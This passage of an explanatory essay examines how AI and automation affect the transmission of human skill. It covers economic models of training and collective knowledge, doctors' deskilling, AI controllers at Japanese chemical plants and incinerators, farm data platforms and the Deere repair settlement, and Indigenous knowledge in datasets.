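Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models this worry economically. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and each needs help with routine tasks, which either novices or machines can do. A novice who works beside an expert picks up tacit knowledge and becomes as skilled as that expert. The important quantities are therefore how many novices each expert employs and how far the best experts are ahead of the rest.

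A simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose every generation is the same size and skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else. From one generation to the next, skill then grows by the factor:

$$g = n^{1/\alpha}$$

Here $n$ is the number of novices per working expert, and $\alpha$ is smaller when the best experts are further ahead. For example, there might be 100 experts and 100 novices, with an $\alpha$ of 5. If each working expert needs ten novices, competition leaves the ten best experts to train all the novices, and $g$ is about 1.58, so skill rises by about 58 per cent.

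Now suppose machines take over half of the novices' tasks. Each expert needs only five novices, so 20 experts can find enough help to work. Output rises at once, because the machines are faster than novices and more experts are producing. Every novice still has a job, but half of them now learn from experts ranked 11th to 20th. Skill grows by only 38 per cent in the next generation, whose experts are then less able to teach the one after.

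In Ide's model, a novice would gladly pay to learn from one of the ten best experts, because the training would raise her earnings for the rest of her career, but she has no way to pay. She has no savings, her wage cannot fall below zero, and no bank will lend to her because it could never repossess her know-how. The best experts therefore have too little reason to keep the training places that automation makes unnecessary, and they may automate more than is good for society. The welfare loss depends on the assumption that novices cannot pay, so loans or public grants for training would weaken the result.

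Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts supervision time. If each expert can then run two teams of five, the ten best can again train everyone. Ide thinks the evidence so far points more to lost training places, because several studies find that junior workers have done relatively badly in occupations exposed to AI. But those studies do not show whom the juniors now learn from. Ide's model also makes less allowance for learning from a tool. The customer-support agents stayed faster during software failures, which suggests that newcomers can pick up some know-how without an expert beside them.

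### When accurate advice discourages learning

In a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, summarised in MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the problem is effort rather than access to a teacher. Good decisions require general knowledge, such as how a disease usually develops, and knowledge of the particular case. People normally learn both together. When a programmer tracks down a rare fault, she repairs her own system, and if she posts the solution online, she also adds to what everyone knows. She gains little from what others learn, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

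AI advice about a particular case saves a practitioner the effort of studying it herself. The more accurate the advice is, the less she learns and the less she contributes to general knowledge, which goes out of date unless people keep renewing it. People also find it less worthwhile to study their own cases when general knowledge is poor, so a decline can lead to further decline.

A hypothetical example shows how this produces a tipping point. A profession has 80 units of general knowledge, a tenth of which goes out of date each year, and its members replace the lost eight units by learning. They learn only if the stock is above a threshold, which is 30 without AI, 50 with moderately accurate AI, and 85 with very accurate AI. If the profession adopts the very accurate AI, its stock of 80 is below the threshold, so learning stops and the stock shrinks by a tenth a year, to close to 40 after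 about six years.

Switching to the moderately accurate AI would not help at that point, because the stock, at 40, is below the threshold of 50. But if the profession gave up AI, people would start learning again, and the stock would pass 50 in about three years. The profession could then safely use the moderately accurate AI. This is roughly why Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar propose a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent limit on accuracy. In their model, AI can leave people better off if it is moderately accurate, but does more harm than good if it is very accurate.

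The collapse depends on the assumption that human effort is the main source of new general knowledge and that it drops sharply when AI gives good advice. In a profession with compulsory training, knowledge would erode but not disappear. A collapse is also less likely if forums and networks spread what people learn, or if AI makes its own discoveries, although MIT notes that the effect of those discoveries would have to be very strong to prevent any erosion. The summary cites falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, as suggestive evidence. But a programmer who asks AI instead of a forum may still learn the answer, even though nobody else can read it.

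Limiting an AI's accuracy would be hard to defend in a hospital, because patients would suffer now so that doctors might know more later. Requiring doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's would be easier to justify, provided they still put in enough effort to maintain their skill.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. Robert Wachter, a medical professor whom Rosenbluth interviewed, points out that many doctors would struggle to examine a heart and lungs the way eighteenth-century doctors did, without a stethoscope, and that nobody minds. Similarly, a doctor who can no longer spot tiny polyps unaided may have lost nothing of value if the tool always finds them.

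Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist, replies that AI needs long-term human supervision in a way the stethoscope does not, because somebody has to notice if a model gets worse as patients and equipment change. This is a convincing reason to keep the ability to recognise a missed polyp, but it does not require every doctor to stay as fast or as thorough as before. A hospital might need only some of its doctors to remain able to test the tool properly, as long as it knows which ones can.

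Practitioners also learn new skills by using the tools, such as recognizing when a marked spot is only a fold in the bowel. These skills are useful but may depend on the old ones. A doctor who has never searched a bowel without the tool may struggle to judge what it has missed.

AI can also give people more practice. A trainee could mark the polyps in a recorded examination before seeing the tool's answer, and do this for far more cases than she would see in a month on the ward. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Pilots already practise flying by hand for a similar reason.

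### Temporary rust or lasting loss

Distinguishing a lasting loss of skill from a temporary drop in performance requires testing people repeatedly after the AI is removed. If experienced doctors detect fewer adenomas on their first day without it but recover within a few weeks of ordinary work, they were rusty or inattentive. If a reminder to search carefully restores their detection rate the same day, they still had the skill. A lasting loss would mean that, after months of working without the AI, they still detected fewer adenomas than similar doctors who had never used it.

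The cases should also be equally difficult at each test. Researchers could show doctors a new set of recorded colonoscopies each time, in which a panel has already identified every visible polyp. That would remove the main doubt about the Polish result, but recordings cannot test how well a doctor steers the instrument. To test that, researchers would need real examinations, and they would have to choose at random which doctors use AI first and record how long each doctor spends looking.

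Newcomers need a different test, because they have no earlier performance to recover. The best test would compare trainees who learn with AI to trainees who learn without it, with both groups working unaided at the end of training and again a year later. If those trained with AI catch up after a few weeks of unaided practice, they had learned most of the skill and lacked only fluency. If they need as long as complete beginners, they had never learned it. Hospitals would have to start the study while they can still recruit trainees who have not used the tool.

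## Industrial plants run by models trained on plant and operator records

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a computer model has for more than four years set two valves that operators used to set by hand. Anyone hired there since 2022 may never have set them. Models also run parts of refineries and waste incinerators, and companies often present them as replacements for operators with years of experience. Some of these models learned from such operators, but others learned mainly how the plant responds when a valve moves and may contain little of anyone's know-how.

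### Feedback loops, predictive control and operators

Simple feedback loops do most of the routine work in a chemical plant. Each loop measures one quantity, such as the level of liquid in a tank, compares it with a target and moves a valve to close the gap. The usual kind, called PID control, adds up three corrections:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u(t)$ is how far the loop moves the valve from its usual position, $e(t)$ is the gap between the target and the measurement, and engineers choose the three constants. Suppose a tank's level is 2 percentage points too low, has averaged 2 points too low over the past ten minutes, and is now rising by half a point a minute. With constants of 3, 0.1 and 2, the first term opens the inlet valve by 6 points because of the current gap. The second adds 2 because the gap has lasted, and the third subtracts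 1 because the level is rising.

PID control works poorly when several things disturb a process at once or the target often changes, according to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control equipment. Many plants therefore add a second layer, advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the PID loops' targets. For example, if colder material is about to enter a column, this layer can increase the heating before the temperature drops. It works less well when a liquid vaporises suddenly, the raw material changes a lot or somebody alters the machinery.

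Operators handle the situations for which engineers have not managed to write adequate rules. For example, when rain suddenly cools a column, an experienced operator may switch off the automatic control, change the settings and watch what happens. Much of the plant's practical know-how therefore lies in handling these situations. Separate safety mechanisms called interlocks block dangerous actions, whether a person or an automatic system is controlling the valves.

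### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and uses a distillation tower to separate it from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The liquid in the tower has to stay near a set level to protect the product's quality, and the company wants to heat the tower with as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Staff had tried and failed to automate this with the two existing layers of control. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes.

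The project began in August 2020, when the chemical company JSR owned the plant. ENEOS, an oil company, bought that part of JSR in 2022 and named it ENEOS Materials. The team built a simulator of the plant and trained a reinforcement learning program on it by trial and error. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement says the simulator came from the plant's design information, while Control Global says the team used plant data. Both may be true, but in either case the program did not learn by copying operators' valve movements.

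Human knowledge entered partly through the reward. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, explained in Yokogawa (2023) that a reliable controller needs a reward that closely reflects knowledge of process control. A much simplified reward for the tower might be:

$$r = -w_1\,|L - L^{*}| - w_2\,S$$

Here $L$ is the level as a percentage, $L^{*}$ is its target and $S$ is the steam used, in tonnes. If $w_1$ is 1 and $w_2$ is 0.5, the program loses as much reward for a one-point error in the level as for two extra tonnes of steam. Whoever designs the reward has to put a number on a trade-off that operators had made by judgement.

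The team then checked the model against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and against live data. They also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said this long review helped them understand and trust the model.

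On 17 January 2022 the model took direct control of the valves and ran them for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Rules limited what it could do, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could switch it off at any time. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that several operators phoned a colleague during the run to ask whether to switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The company formally adopted the model in 2023, after almost a year of operation in which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Control Global reports that the model is still in routine use and cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control.

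### How good the Yokkaichi evidence is

Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, which reports a talk at Yokogawa's customer conference. The other detailed accounts of the run are Yokogawa's press releases and a customer story on its website. The two research papers Yokogawa cites report tests of the algorithm on a model of a vinyl acetate plant, so they do not confirm what happened at the tower. There seems to be no independent or peer-reviewed measurement of the algorithm's performance there.

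The 40 per cent reduction is relative only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement. If that were a tenth of all the steam the plant used, the plant's total would have fallen by 4 per cent. The published accounts do not give the length of the earlier period or show whether the plant was producing the same amount in both periods. A large saving is still plausible, because someone who adjusts the valves every 15 minutes may use extra steam as a safety margin, and staff said that a person cannot operate both valves at once.

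The evidence that the controller is reliable is stronger than the evidence about how much it saves, since the company would be unlikely to leave it in control for four years if it kept spoiling the butadiene. It is less clear how well the model handled changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after the company modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to the customer story, however, a new, more stable version started work after a shutdown in April 2022. These may have been different shutdowns. If the company retrained the model for the modified plant, the case is much weaker evidence of the model's ability to adapt.

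### Learning from plant records at Kawasaki

ENEOS has a separate project at its Kawasaki refinery with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) reports a two-day trial of a system that monitored 25 important quantities and adjusted 12 valves on a unit that extracts butadiene. Preferred Networks announced this trial six weeks before the Yokkaichi run began, although Sakura called Yokkaichi the first reported case of AI directly controlling a chemical plant's outputs.

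The butadiene system has run continuously since January 2023. It uses 363 sensors and adjusted nine valves at once in later tests, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). A year later, ENEOS and Preferred Networks started a larger system on the unit that distils crude oil. Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024) reports that this system uses 930 sensors, controls 24 quantities and adjusts 13 valves, and that it has to keep the unit steady when the refinery switches to a different crude. ENEOS claims on its web page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the systems are more economical, stable and efficient than manual operation, but it gives no figures.

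These announcements emphasise that the work used to require operators with years of experience, which makes it sound as if the models learned from them. An official Japanese document on AI in petroleum plants gives a more precise description. In the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), the Kawasaki model learns how past process data relate to future results, such as the flow rate or the properties of the product. It therefore learns something different from a clone:

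$$\text{copying the operator:}\;\; a_t \approx \pi(s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{modelling the plant:}\;\; s_{t+1} \approx f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the plant at time $t$, and $a_t$ is what the operator did. Suppose the records show that the level was high, the operator opened a valve from 40 to 45 per cent, and the level fell by 3 centimetres. A clone, $\pi$, learns to open the valve to 45 per cent when the level is high. A model of the plant, $f$, learns to predict that this movement lowers the level by 3 centimetres. A control program can then use $f$ to compare many possible valve movements, including some no operator has tried.

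Operators still influence what such a model can learn, because the records include their actions. If they always moved two valves together, the records would not show what either valve does alone. Preferred Networks added simulated data, which could fill some of these gaps. According to its 2021 announcement, the system predicts which valve operations are needed partly from past operations, so it may also have learned some of the operators' choices. The official document came out before the trial, and the design could have changed in between.

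That design included a warning for when the plant moved outside the range of the training data. This is a sensible precaution, but it is most useful if somebody on duty knows how to run the unit in those conditions.

### Systems that copy operators

NTT Communications, a Japanese telecommunications company, first worked with a Yokogawa subsidiary to try to reproduce what happened inside a chemical reactor from operating data. The process was too complex for this, according to NTT Communications' *AI Solution to Assist the Operations of Complex Chemical Plants*. NTT Communications instead trained a model to imitate operators' past actions in processes that were hard to control automatically, and began selling it in April 2022. The model suggests a setting and shows which factors led to it, and the operator decides what to do.

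NTT Communications reports that the model's output matched the operators' actions with "extremely high accuracy" in tests, but gives no number. Agreement with the operators does not show that the plant ran any better. The company accepts that a copy of human work can hardly control a plant better than people do, though matching them may be enough for a firm that is about to lose its best operators.

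Like the flight and crane clones, a model that copies plant operators can fail in situations missing from its records. In *Industrial Plant Automation with Behavioral Cloning and Its Calibration* (2025), Katashima, Mizuno and colleagues at NTT Communications studied this problem on a simulated chemical reactor and tested adding the proportional term of PID control to the clone's output. If the clone lets the temperature drift from its target, this term pushes it back in proportion to the error, but engineers again have to supply the target.

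Waste incinerators are a natural place to copy operators because household rubbish varies so much in size, shape and material. An automatic controller normally keeps the fire steady, but operators have to watch it and step in when the rubbish changes. JFE Engineering's *第46回優秀環境装置*, a description of an award-winning incinerator, explains how the company turned these interventions into a program. The program sets conditions for changing how fast the rubbish goes in, how fast the grate moves, and two flows of air. A separate AI system uses images of the fire to score how well it is burning, and the scores are meant to be close to the operators' judgement.

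JFE's incinerator control system combines an older expert system with a trained image model. The expert system's written conditions record part of what operators did in a form that engineers can inspect, while the judgement of the flames is in the image model. *Automated Incinerator Operation Technology for Waste to Energy Plants* (Kojima and Suzuki, 2021) reports that incinerators with JFE's technology can burn steadily without operators monitoring or adjusting them.

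The energy company Uniper says that its neural network for a German waste incinerator "learns from the plant's best human operator". The network uses 24 measurements over an 80-minute period to set 12 controls, such as air dampers, and had run for more than 18,000 hours when Uniper described it. Uniper reports that the plant burned more waste and produced more steam. A network that only copied the best operator could achieve this by matching that operator on every shift, including those that weaker operators used to cover. But Uniper also says that the tool continuously optimises itself, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from copying the operator.

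Training a model to copy operators makes less sense if the operators do not run the process well. Schlappa, Hegemann and Spinler (2024), in *Optimizing Control of Waste Incineration Plants Using Reinforcement Learning and Digital Twins*, argue that operators of German incinerators rely on a few controls and rarely intervene, so the plants burn waste inefficiently. They investigated reinforcement learning as an alternative. An operator watching several units may have good reasons to intervene rarely, but a model trained to copy that operator would do the same even if it could intervene more often.

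### What became of the operators' know-how

The six-month review at Yokkaichi was a good opportunity to record what the operators knew. Each time an operator rejected a recommendation, an engineer could have asked why and recorded the answer along with the state of the tower. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa say they refined the model using knowledge from the plant, so they probably discussed some of these reasons. But the published accounts do not mention a record that a future operator could consult. The controller's weights are unlikely to contain the operators' reasons either, because it learned on a simulator.

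Operators may have learned something from the controller. Staff told Yokogawa that it sometimes moves the valves in ways "humans would never think of" and that people can gain know-how by watching it. Grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in a similar way and were tested afterwards, but nobody seems to have tested the operators. If they have learned to run the tower better, they should use less steam when running it by hand than they did before 2022. NTT Communications makes a similar claim in *ノンコーディングAI 開発ツール「Node-AI」* (2022), which describes skill passing from people to AI and back. The tool's display of contributing factors could show a trainee which readings to look at, but the company does not report a trial with trainees.

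The operators at Yokkaichi do not seem to have felt that automation took their craft from them. Staff described the valves as a heavy workload and said everyone wanted to automate them. Operators also had less bargaining power than the worker in Gans and Landry's model, because the controller could train without records of their work. They could have held up the project by rejecting the controller's advice during the review, but the accounts describe no attempt to do so.

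It is also unclear who could take over if the controller failed. Staff said they could stop the AI and go back to normal operation, but on this tower that meant people adjusting two valves by hand. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the controller has replaced roughly 140,000 manual adjustments in four years. None of the published accounts of Yokkaichi or Kawasaki says whether new staff practise running the units by hand.

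Newcomers may also have fewer people to learn from. Hino, Chiba and colleagues (2026) report in *Labor Savings Achieved through Application of MaiDAS® to Large-Scale Overseas Waste-to-Energy Plant* that an automated system at a plant with four incinerators cut manual operations by about 76 per cent, after which the plant reduced staffing to one operator per shift. A beginner there can work beside a veteran only if the company pays for a second person. The remaining interventions may also be the hardest, so although they give experts useful practice, they are a poor place for a beginner to start.

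ENEOS Materials could test how well operators at Yokkaichi run the process by hand, and do so fairly cheaply, with a simulator like the one used to train the controller. It could give operators hired before and after 2022 the same simulated rainstorm, with the controller switched off, and compare how well they held the level and how much steam they used.

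## Farm data platforms and farmers' knowledge of their land

A farm data platform collects records from the machines that plant, fertilise and harvest a field, and uses them to advise the farmer. The advice often comes as a prescription map, a file that sets how much seed or fertiliser to apply at each spot. Farmers used to base these decisions on their own knowledge of the land, and Scott would have called much of that knowledge metis. Like the model at Kawasaki, a farm model learns mainly how a field responds, so it can give good advice without containing the farmer's reasons.

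### From the field to the map

A modern combine harvester has a satellite receiver and a sensor that measures how much grain comes in. A combine that cuts a strip 10 metres wide at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 square metres each second. If 15 kilograms of grain come in during that second, the yield is one kilogram per square metre, or 10 tonnes per hectare. The grain takes several seconds to reach the sensor, so software matches each reading to the place where the combine cut that grain. Planters and spreaders log what they apply in a similar way.

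The machines send these logs to the platform, which adds information about soil and weather. According to eCampusOntario's *Perspective*, a textbook chapter on digital agriculture, analysts also add satellite data, and farmers use the results to decide when to plant, irrigate or apply chemicals. The company running the platform can pool records from thousands of farms, which cover far more soils, seasons and fertiliser rates than one farmer could experience in a lifetime. It trains a model on these records to predict yield. Another program then uses the model to test different fertiliser rates for each part of a field and marks the most profitable rate for each part on the map. The spreader reads the map and adjusts its rate as it crosses the field.

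### The wet corner

Suppose that, on most of a field, the yield in tonnes per hectare depends on nitrogen fertiliser like this:

$$Y = 6 + 0.05N - 0.00015N^2$$

Here $N$ is the nitrogen applied, in kilograms per hectare. Each extra kilogram adds $0.05 - 0.0003N$ tonnes of grain, so the gain shrinks as the farmer applies more. If a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 0.005 tonnes of grain, she should stop at 150 kilograms, where the gain has fallen to 0.005 tonnes. The yield is then about 10.1 tonnes.

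One corner of the field floods, so the crop there gets less out of the fertiliser. The coefficient falls from 0.05 to 0.035, the best rate falls to 100 kilograms, and the yield at that rate is 8 tonnes. The farmer knew that the corner floods, but the map records only the rate of 100 kilograms.

Then she lays a drain, and the corner starts to respond like the rest of the field. The best rate there is now 150, but the map still has 100, so she loses 0.375 tonnes per hectare a year after allowing for the price of the extra fertiliser. She may not notice, because the yield there has risen from 8 tonnes to 9.5.

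The next harvest will not necessarily correct the map. A yield of 9.5 tonnes at 100 kilograms of nitrogen would fit equally well whether the corner now responds better to nitrogen or the drain added 1.5 tonnes at every rate, in which case 100 kilograms would still be the best rate. To tell which is true, somebody has to apply a different rate to part of the corner. A strip at 150 kilograms would yield about 10.1 tonnes if the response had improved and 9.4 if it had not, although differences in soil and weather would make the result less clear in a real field.

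A farmer who knows why the rate was low has good reason to try a higher one on that strip as soon as the drain is in. A model could also adjust if the platform recorded drainage and somebody entered the new drain. The farmer may know that the corner floods but not whether it needs 100 kilograms of fertiliser or 120, and she may never have noticed another patch where fertiliser does little good.

### Cotton seed in Warangal

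The best-known research on farmers' deskilling is about seed and predates farm data platforms. *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal* (Stone, 2007) draws on several years of fieldwork in a cotton-growing district of southern India where farmers were adopting Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to produce its own insecticide. Bt cotton's share of the local seed market rose from 12 per cent in 2003 to 62 per cent in 2005, according to GMWatch's *Effect of genetically modified crops on developing countries* (2007). Monsanto, the company behind Bt cotton, took the rise as a sign that farmers had experimented and managed their crops well.

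Stone instead found local fads for particular seeds, unconnected with soil or climate, and farmers often did not know what they were planting, according to innovations-report's *Study explores the effect of genetically modified crops on developing countries*. They relied on word of mouth rather than their own trials. Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified crops add new layer to Indian farming* attributes this partly to the speed of change and the overwhelming number of choices.

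Changeable weather and the fast turnover of seeds can both prevent farmers from learning which seed to plant. Suppose one seed yields 10 per cent more than another, while the weather moves yields up or down by 30 per cent. A farmer who plants one seed this year and the other next year can conclude almost nothing. She could plant them side by side, but the result is of little use if shops no longer sell the better seed by the following season.

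Farmers who copy a neighbour may still get a good crop. Stone later reported that cotton yields in his Warangal villages had risen after the switch to Bt cotton, and that farmers sprayed less. They apparently got a better crop while failing to learn how to choose one. A platform could also keep a farmer from learning if its owner updated the model every winter and she could not tell why her rates had changed. But it could also give her a reliable record of what she planted in each place and how it did, which the Warangal growers badly lacked.

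In *Surveillance agriculture and peasant autonomy* (2022), Stone gave the name "surveillance agriculture" to digital technologies that take over farming decisions, which he saw beginning to reach small farmers in poorer countries. He thought people too readily assume that precision agriculture is entirely beneficial, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Big data arrives on the farm* (2022). His argument is a warning about what these systems are meant to do, not evidence of their effects on skill. Ogunyiola and Gardezi noted in *Restoring sense out of disorder* (2022) that researchers knew little about how precision agriculture changes farmers' skills or their view of themselves.

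### What farmers do with the maps

*Where do skills reside in agriculture*, from the Institute of Development Studies, argues that technology can also teach farmers new skills. It introduces a collection of research to which Stone contributed. Stone treats skill as a continuing process of learning and deciding rather than a stock of knowledge, much as Piore does for factory workers. On that view, a farmer who can still describe every field from memory may be losing her skill if she has stopped learning anything new about them.

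Some tools leave the farmer plenty to decide. CropSAT, a Swedish service, uses satellite images to map how dense and green a crop is, and the farmer chooses how much nitrogen each shade on the map should get. Christina Lundström and Jessica Lindblom studied farmers using it and reported in 2018 that the farmers combined the images with what they knew of their fields, and that the tool could help them get better at seeing differences in the crop. The satellite image alone can't show whether a pale patch needs more nitrogen or is waterlogged, in which case adding nitrogen could be a waste. The study was small and did not measure how well the farmers could judge a crop without the images.

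Precision equipment also makes field experiments easier. In a project led from the University of Illinois by the economist David Bullock, farmers load a map that deliberately varies the seed or fertiliser rate across a field, and the combine records each plot's yield. A farmer can learn from such a trial how her own land responds to different rates, which she could not learn by always applying the recommended one. Trials reduce yield somewhat wherever the rate is too high or too low, so a farmer who doubts that her land will change has little reason to keep running them.

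How much farmers can learn also depends on who designs the tools. The sociologist Michael Carolan compared users of commercial platforms with members of Farm Hack, a network for sharing designs for farm tools that members can build and modify themselves. He argued that digital technology is compatible with very different kinds of farming, some of which leave farmers much more control. Kelly Bronson interviewed people developing digital tools and found that they mostly had large growers of commodity crops in mind. A farmer who grows ten crops on a small farm may therefore get advice from a model trained on data from few farms like hers, and she probably needs to rely on her own judgement more than a large maize grower does.

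### Who controls the records

Farmers are in a stronger position than employees whose work companies record, because no employer owns what farmers produce. But copyright generally doesn't protect bare facts, such as the yield of a field. When a platform promises that farmers "own" their data, they usually have only the rights that the contract gives them.

In the United States, the main rules on farm data are voluntary. In 2014 the American Farm Bureau Federation, other farm groups and several large companies agreed on the *Privacy and Security Principles for Farm Data*. Under these principles, farmers own information generated on their farms, and companies should collect it only with explicit consent and explain how they use it and whom they share it with. A certification scheme, Ag Data Transparent, checks companies' contracts against the principles and publishes their answers. This can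 help farmers choose between platforms, but certification does not guarantee generous terms.

The principles also let farmers take their data elsewhere, except data that the company has anonymized or combined with other farms' data, which is much of what a pooled model learns from. Platform contracts commonly let the company use combined data for its own products. Deleting one farmer's records does not remove their influence from a model already trained on them. A single farmer, like a single employee at Meta, also has little leverage.

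The European Union's Data Act, a binding law that has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected machines, including tractors, the right to the data their use produces and to have the manufacturer send it to a company they choose. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use the non-personal data itself. Since 12 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to design new machines so that users can access the data directly where this is relevant and technically feasible. Manufacturers can protect trade secrets, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving them more grounds to refuse to share data.

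These rights cover raw data, data the manufacturer has processed enough to make usable, and the information needed to interpret both. They do not cover conclusions that a company draws with its own complex algorithms. In the nitrogen example, the farmer could get the logs of what she spread and harvested and give them to another adviser, but she could not demand the model that produced the number 100. With good logs, the adviser might fit a new curve, but would still have to ask her about the flooding.

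### The repair dispute with John Deere

A farmer also needs control of the machines that make the records and follow the map. Modern tractors depend on software, and a mechanic may be unable to finish a repair without a program that recognises the new part. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, and the states of Illinois and Minnesota sued the tractor manufacturer Deere & Company. Three more states joined later. According to the FTC, Deere made the only software that could perform every electronic repair on its equipment and supplied it only to authorised dealers, so farmers waited longer and paid more. CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* reports that Deere denied this, arguing that it could not monopolise a service it does not directly provide.

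Deere began selling a fuller repair tool, Operations Center PRO Service, in 2025. It cost farmers $195 a year for each machine and independent technicians $5,995, according to USAgNet's *John Deere Gets Access to Competitor Data in FTC Case*. A year later it had about a thousand daily users, according to Wired, as quoted in Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026). That is few for so large a manufacturer, although farmers don't need a repair tool every day if their tractors are working.

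On 8 July 2026, Deere settled with the FTC and the five states without admitting or denying wrongdoing. For ten years, it must offer farmers and independent mechanics repair resources equivalent to those its dealers get, on fair and reasonable terms. Stempel (2026) reports in *Deere settles lawsuit by FTC, states over equipment repair restrictions* that Deere must also offer new tools once more than half of its dealers have them. The settlement needs a judge's approval to become a binding court order, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. It has until 31 December 2026 to provide some of the resources, including reprogramming without an internet connection.

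Farmers have a separate $99 million settlement with Deere over what they paid for past repairs, which covers more than 200,000 customers. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* puts the average payment at roughly $395 after legal fees, though actual payments will depend on how many hours of dealer labour each farmer bought and how many farmers claim. Critics consider this far too little. Claims close on 31 December 2026, and the court will hold a hearing on 19 January 2027 to decide whether the deal is fair, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

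Dealers who cannot fix a machine send the problem to Deere's technical assistance centre, which publishes solutions for other dealers. The FTC settlement will also let farmers and independent mechanics search these solutions, along with manuals and diagrams, using any AI-enhanced search that Deere provides. But the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) excludes the dealer's original report and the messages exchanged with Deere before it published a solution. A farmer may therefore learn which part to replace without learning what the first mechanic noticed or which other explanations he ruled out.

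The order defines a repair tool as necessary if the equipment will not work fully to factory specifications without it. A spreader that puts exactly 100 kilograms on the drained corner meets its specifications, so the farmer's new right to repair it gives her no claim to the model that set the rate.

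## Indigenous and local ecological knowledge in AI datasets

Indigenous or local ecological knowledge is what communities know about the animals, plants, weather and land they live with. A farmer may be the only person who knows why one corner of her field floods, but knowledge of sea ice or animal tracks usually belongs to a whole community, which has built it up over generations and may have rules about who can learn it. Indigenous and local knowledge increasingly appears in databases and AI training data.

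### Tracks, ice and rules about who may know

The Juǀ'hoansi are a San people who live on the edge of the Kalahari in Namibia. Selibas (2024) describes a master tracker, /Ui G/Aqo, who concluded from marks in dry grass that six wild dogs had killed an impala there two days earlier and dragged it away. *Tracking and the interpretation of spoor* (Stander et al., 1997) reports a test in which a team of Juǀ'hoansi trackers correctly reconstructed what animals had done in 98 per cent of 569 cases. The trackers could also recognise individual animals they knew.

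Inuit hunters near Sanikiluaq, in Hudson Bay, test sea ice by striking it with a harpoon. A hunter can record that the ice was safe at a certain spot on a certain morning, but the record doesn't contain the feel of the harpoon going in, which he will need to judge the ice at the next spot. If a form offers only "thick" and "thin", the record also loses any distinction that hunters make in Inuktitut but that English speakers don't make.

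Some communities also restrict access to certain knowledge. *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge* (Agrawal 1995) mentions the Bororo of Brazil, among whom women may not enter the men's communal house. A database open to everyone would break a similar restriction on knowledge. Members of a community may disagree about whether such a rule is fair, but an outsider who publishes the knowledge makes the decision for them.

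### Agrawal's argument against archives

Agrawal criticised development specialists who wanted to save Indigenous knowledge by documenting it and storing it in national and international archives. He shared their respect for the knowledge, but thought the archives would fail for reasons its admirers had themselves given.

People who proposed archiving Indigenous knowledge valued it because it was part of daily life, but archiving would separate it from that life. Farmers and hunters keep changing what they know as their needs and surroundings change, so an archive holds only what they knew when it was recorded. Staff could update the archive, but this would mainly create work for trained cataloguers and data collectors. Agrawal accepted that an archive might preserve some knowledge for a short time, but he doubted that it would stay useful for long.

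Agrawal compared archives to seed banks. Biologists had begun to regard them as the least desirable way to conserve crops, because frozen seeds stop adapting to pests and weather. He argued that if storage works badly for seeds, it should work even worse for knowledge.

He also objected that "knowledge freely available to all does not benefit all equally". Using an archive takes money, computers and usually a European language, which a drug company has and a village healer may not. Archives would therefore weaken the little control that poor people had over what they knew.

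Agrawal wanted people to conserve knowledge where they use it. He thought this would work only if Indigenous peoples controlled their land and decided who could use their knowledge and how. He admitted that this process was poorly understood and that outsiders would have to pay more for access. He also rejected any sharp line between Indigenous and Western knowledge, since farmers also experiment and scientists also depend on local circumstances.

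Agrawal's seed comparison is less one-sided than he suggested. In 2015 researchers withdrew seeds from the Arctic vault at Svalbard to replace a collection that the war in Syria had made inaccessible. The stored seeds were very useful, although people still had to plant them. Agrawal also relied on reasoning and analogy rather than a comparison of communities with and without archives.

### Who retrains the model, and from what

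Part of his criticism seems not to apply to a trained model, because engineers can retrain it on new records. But somebody has to make those records, and someone else may decide which ones are used.

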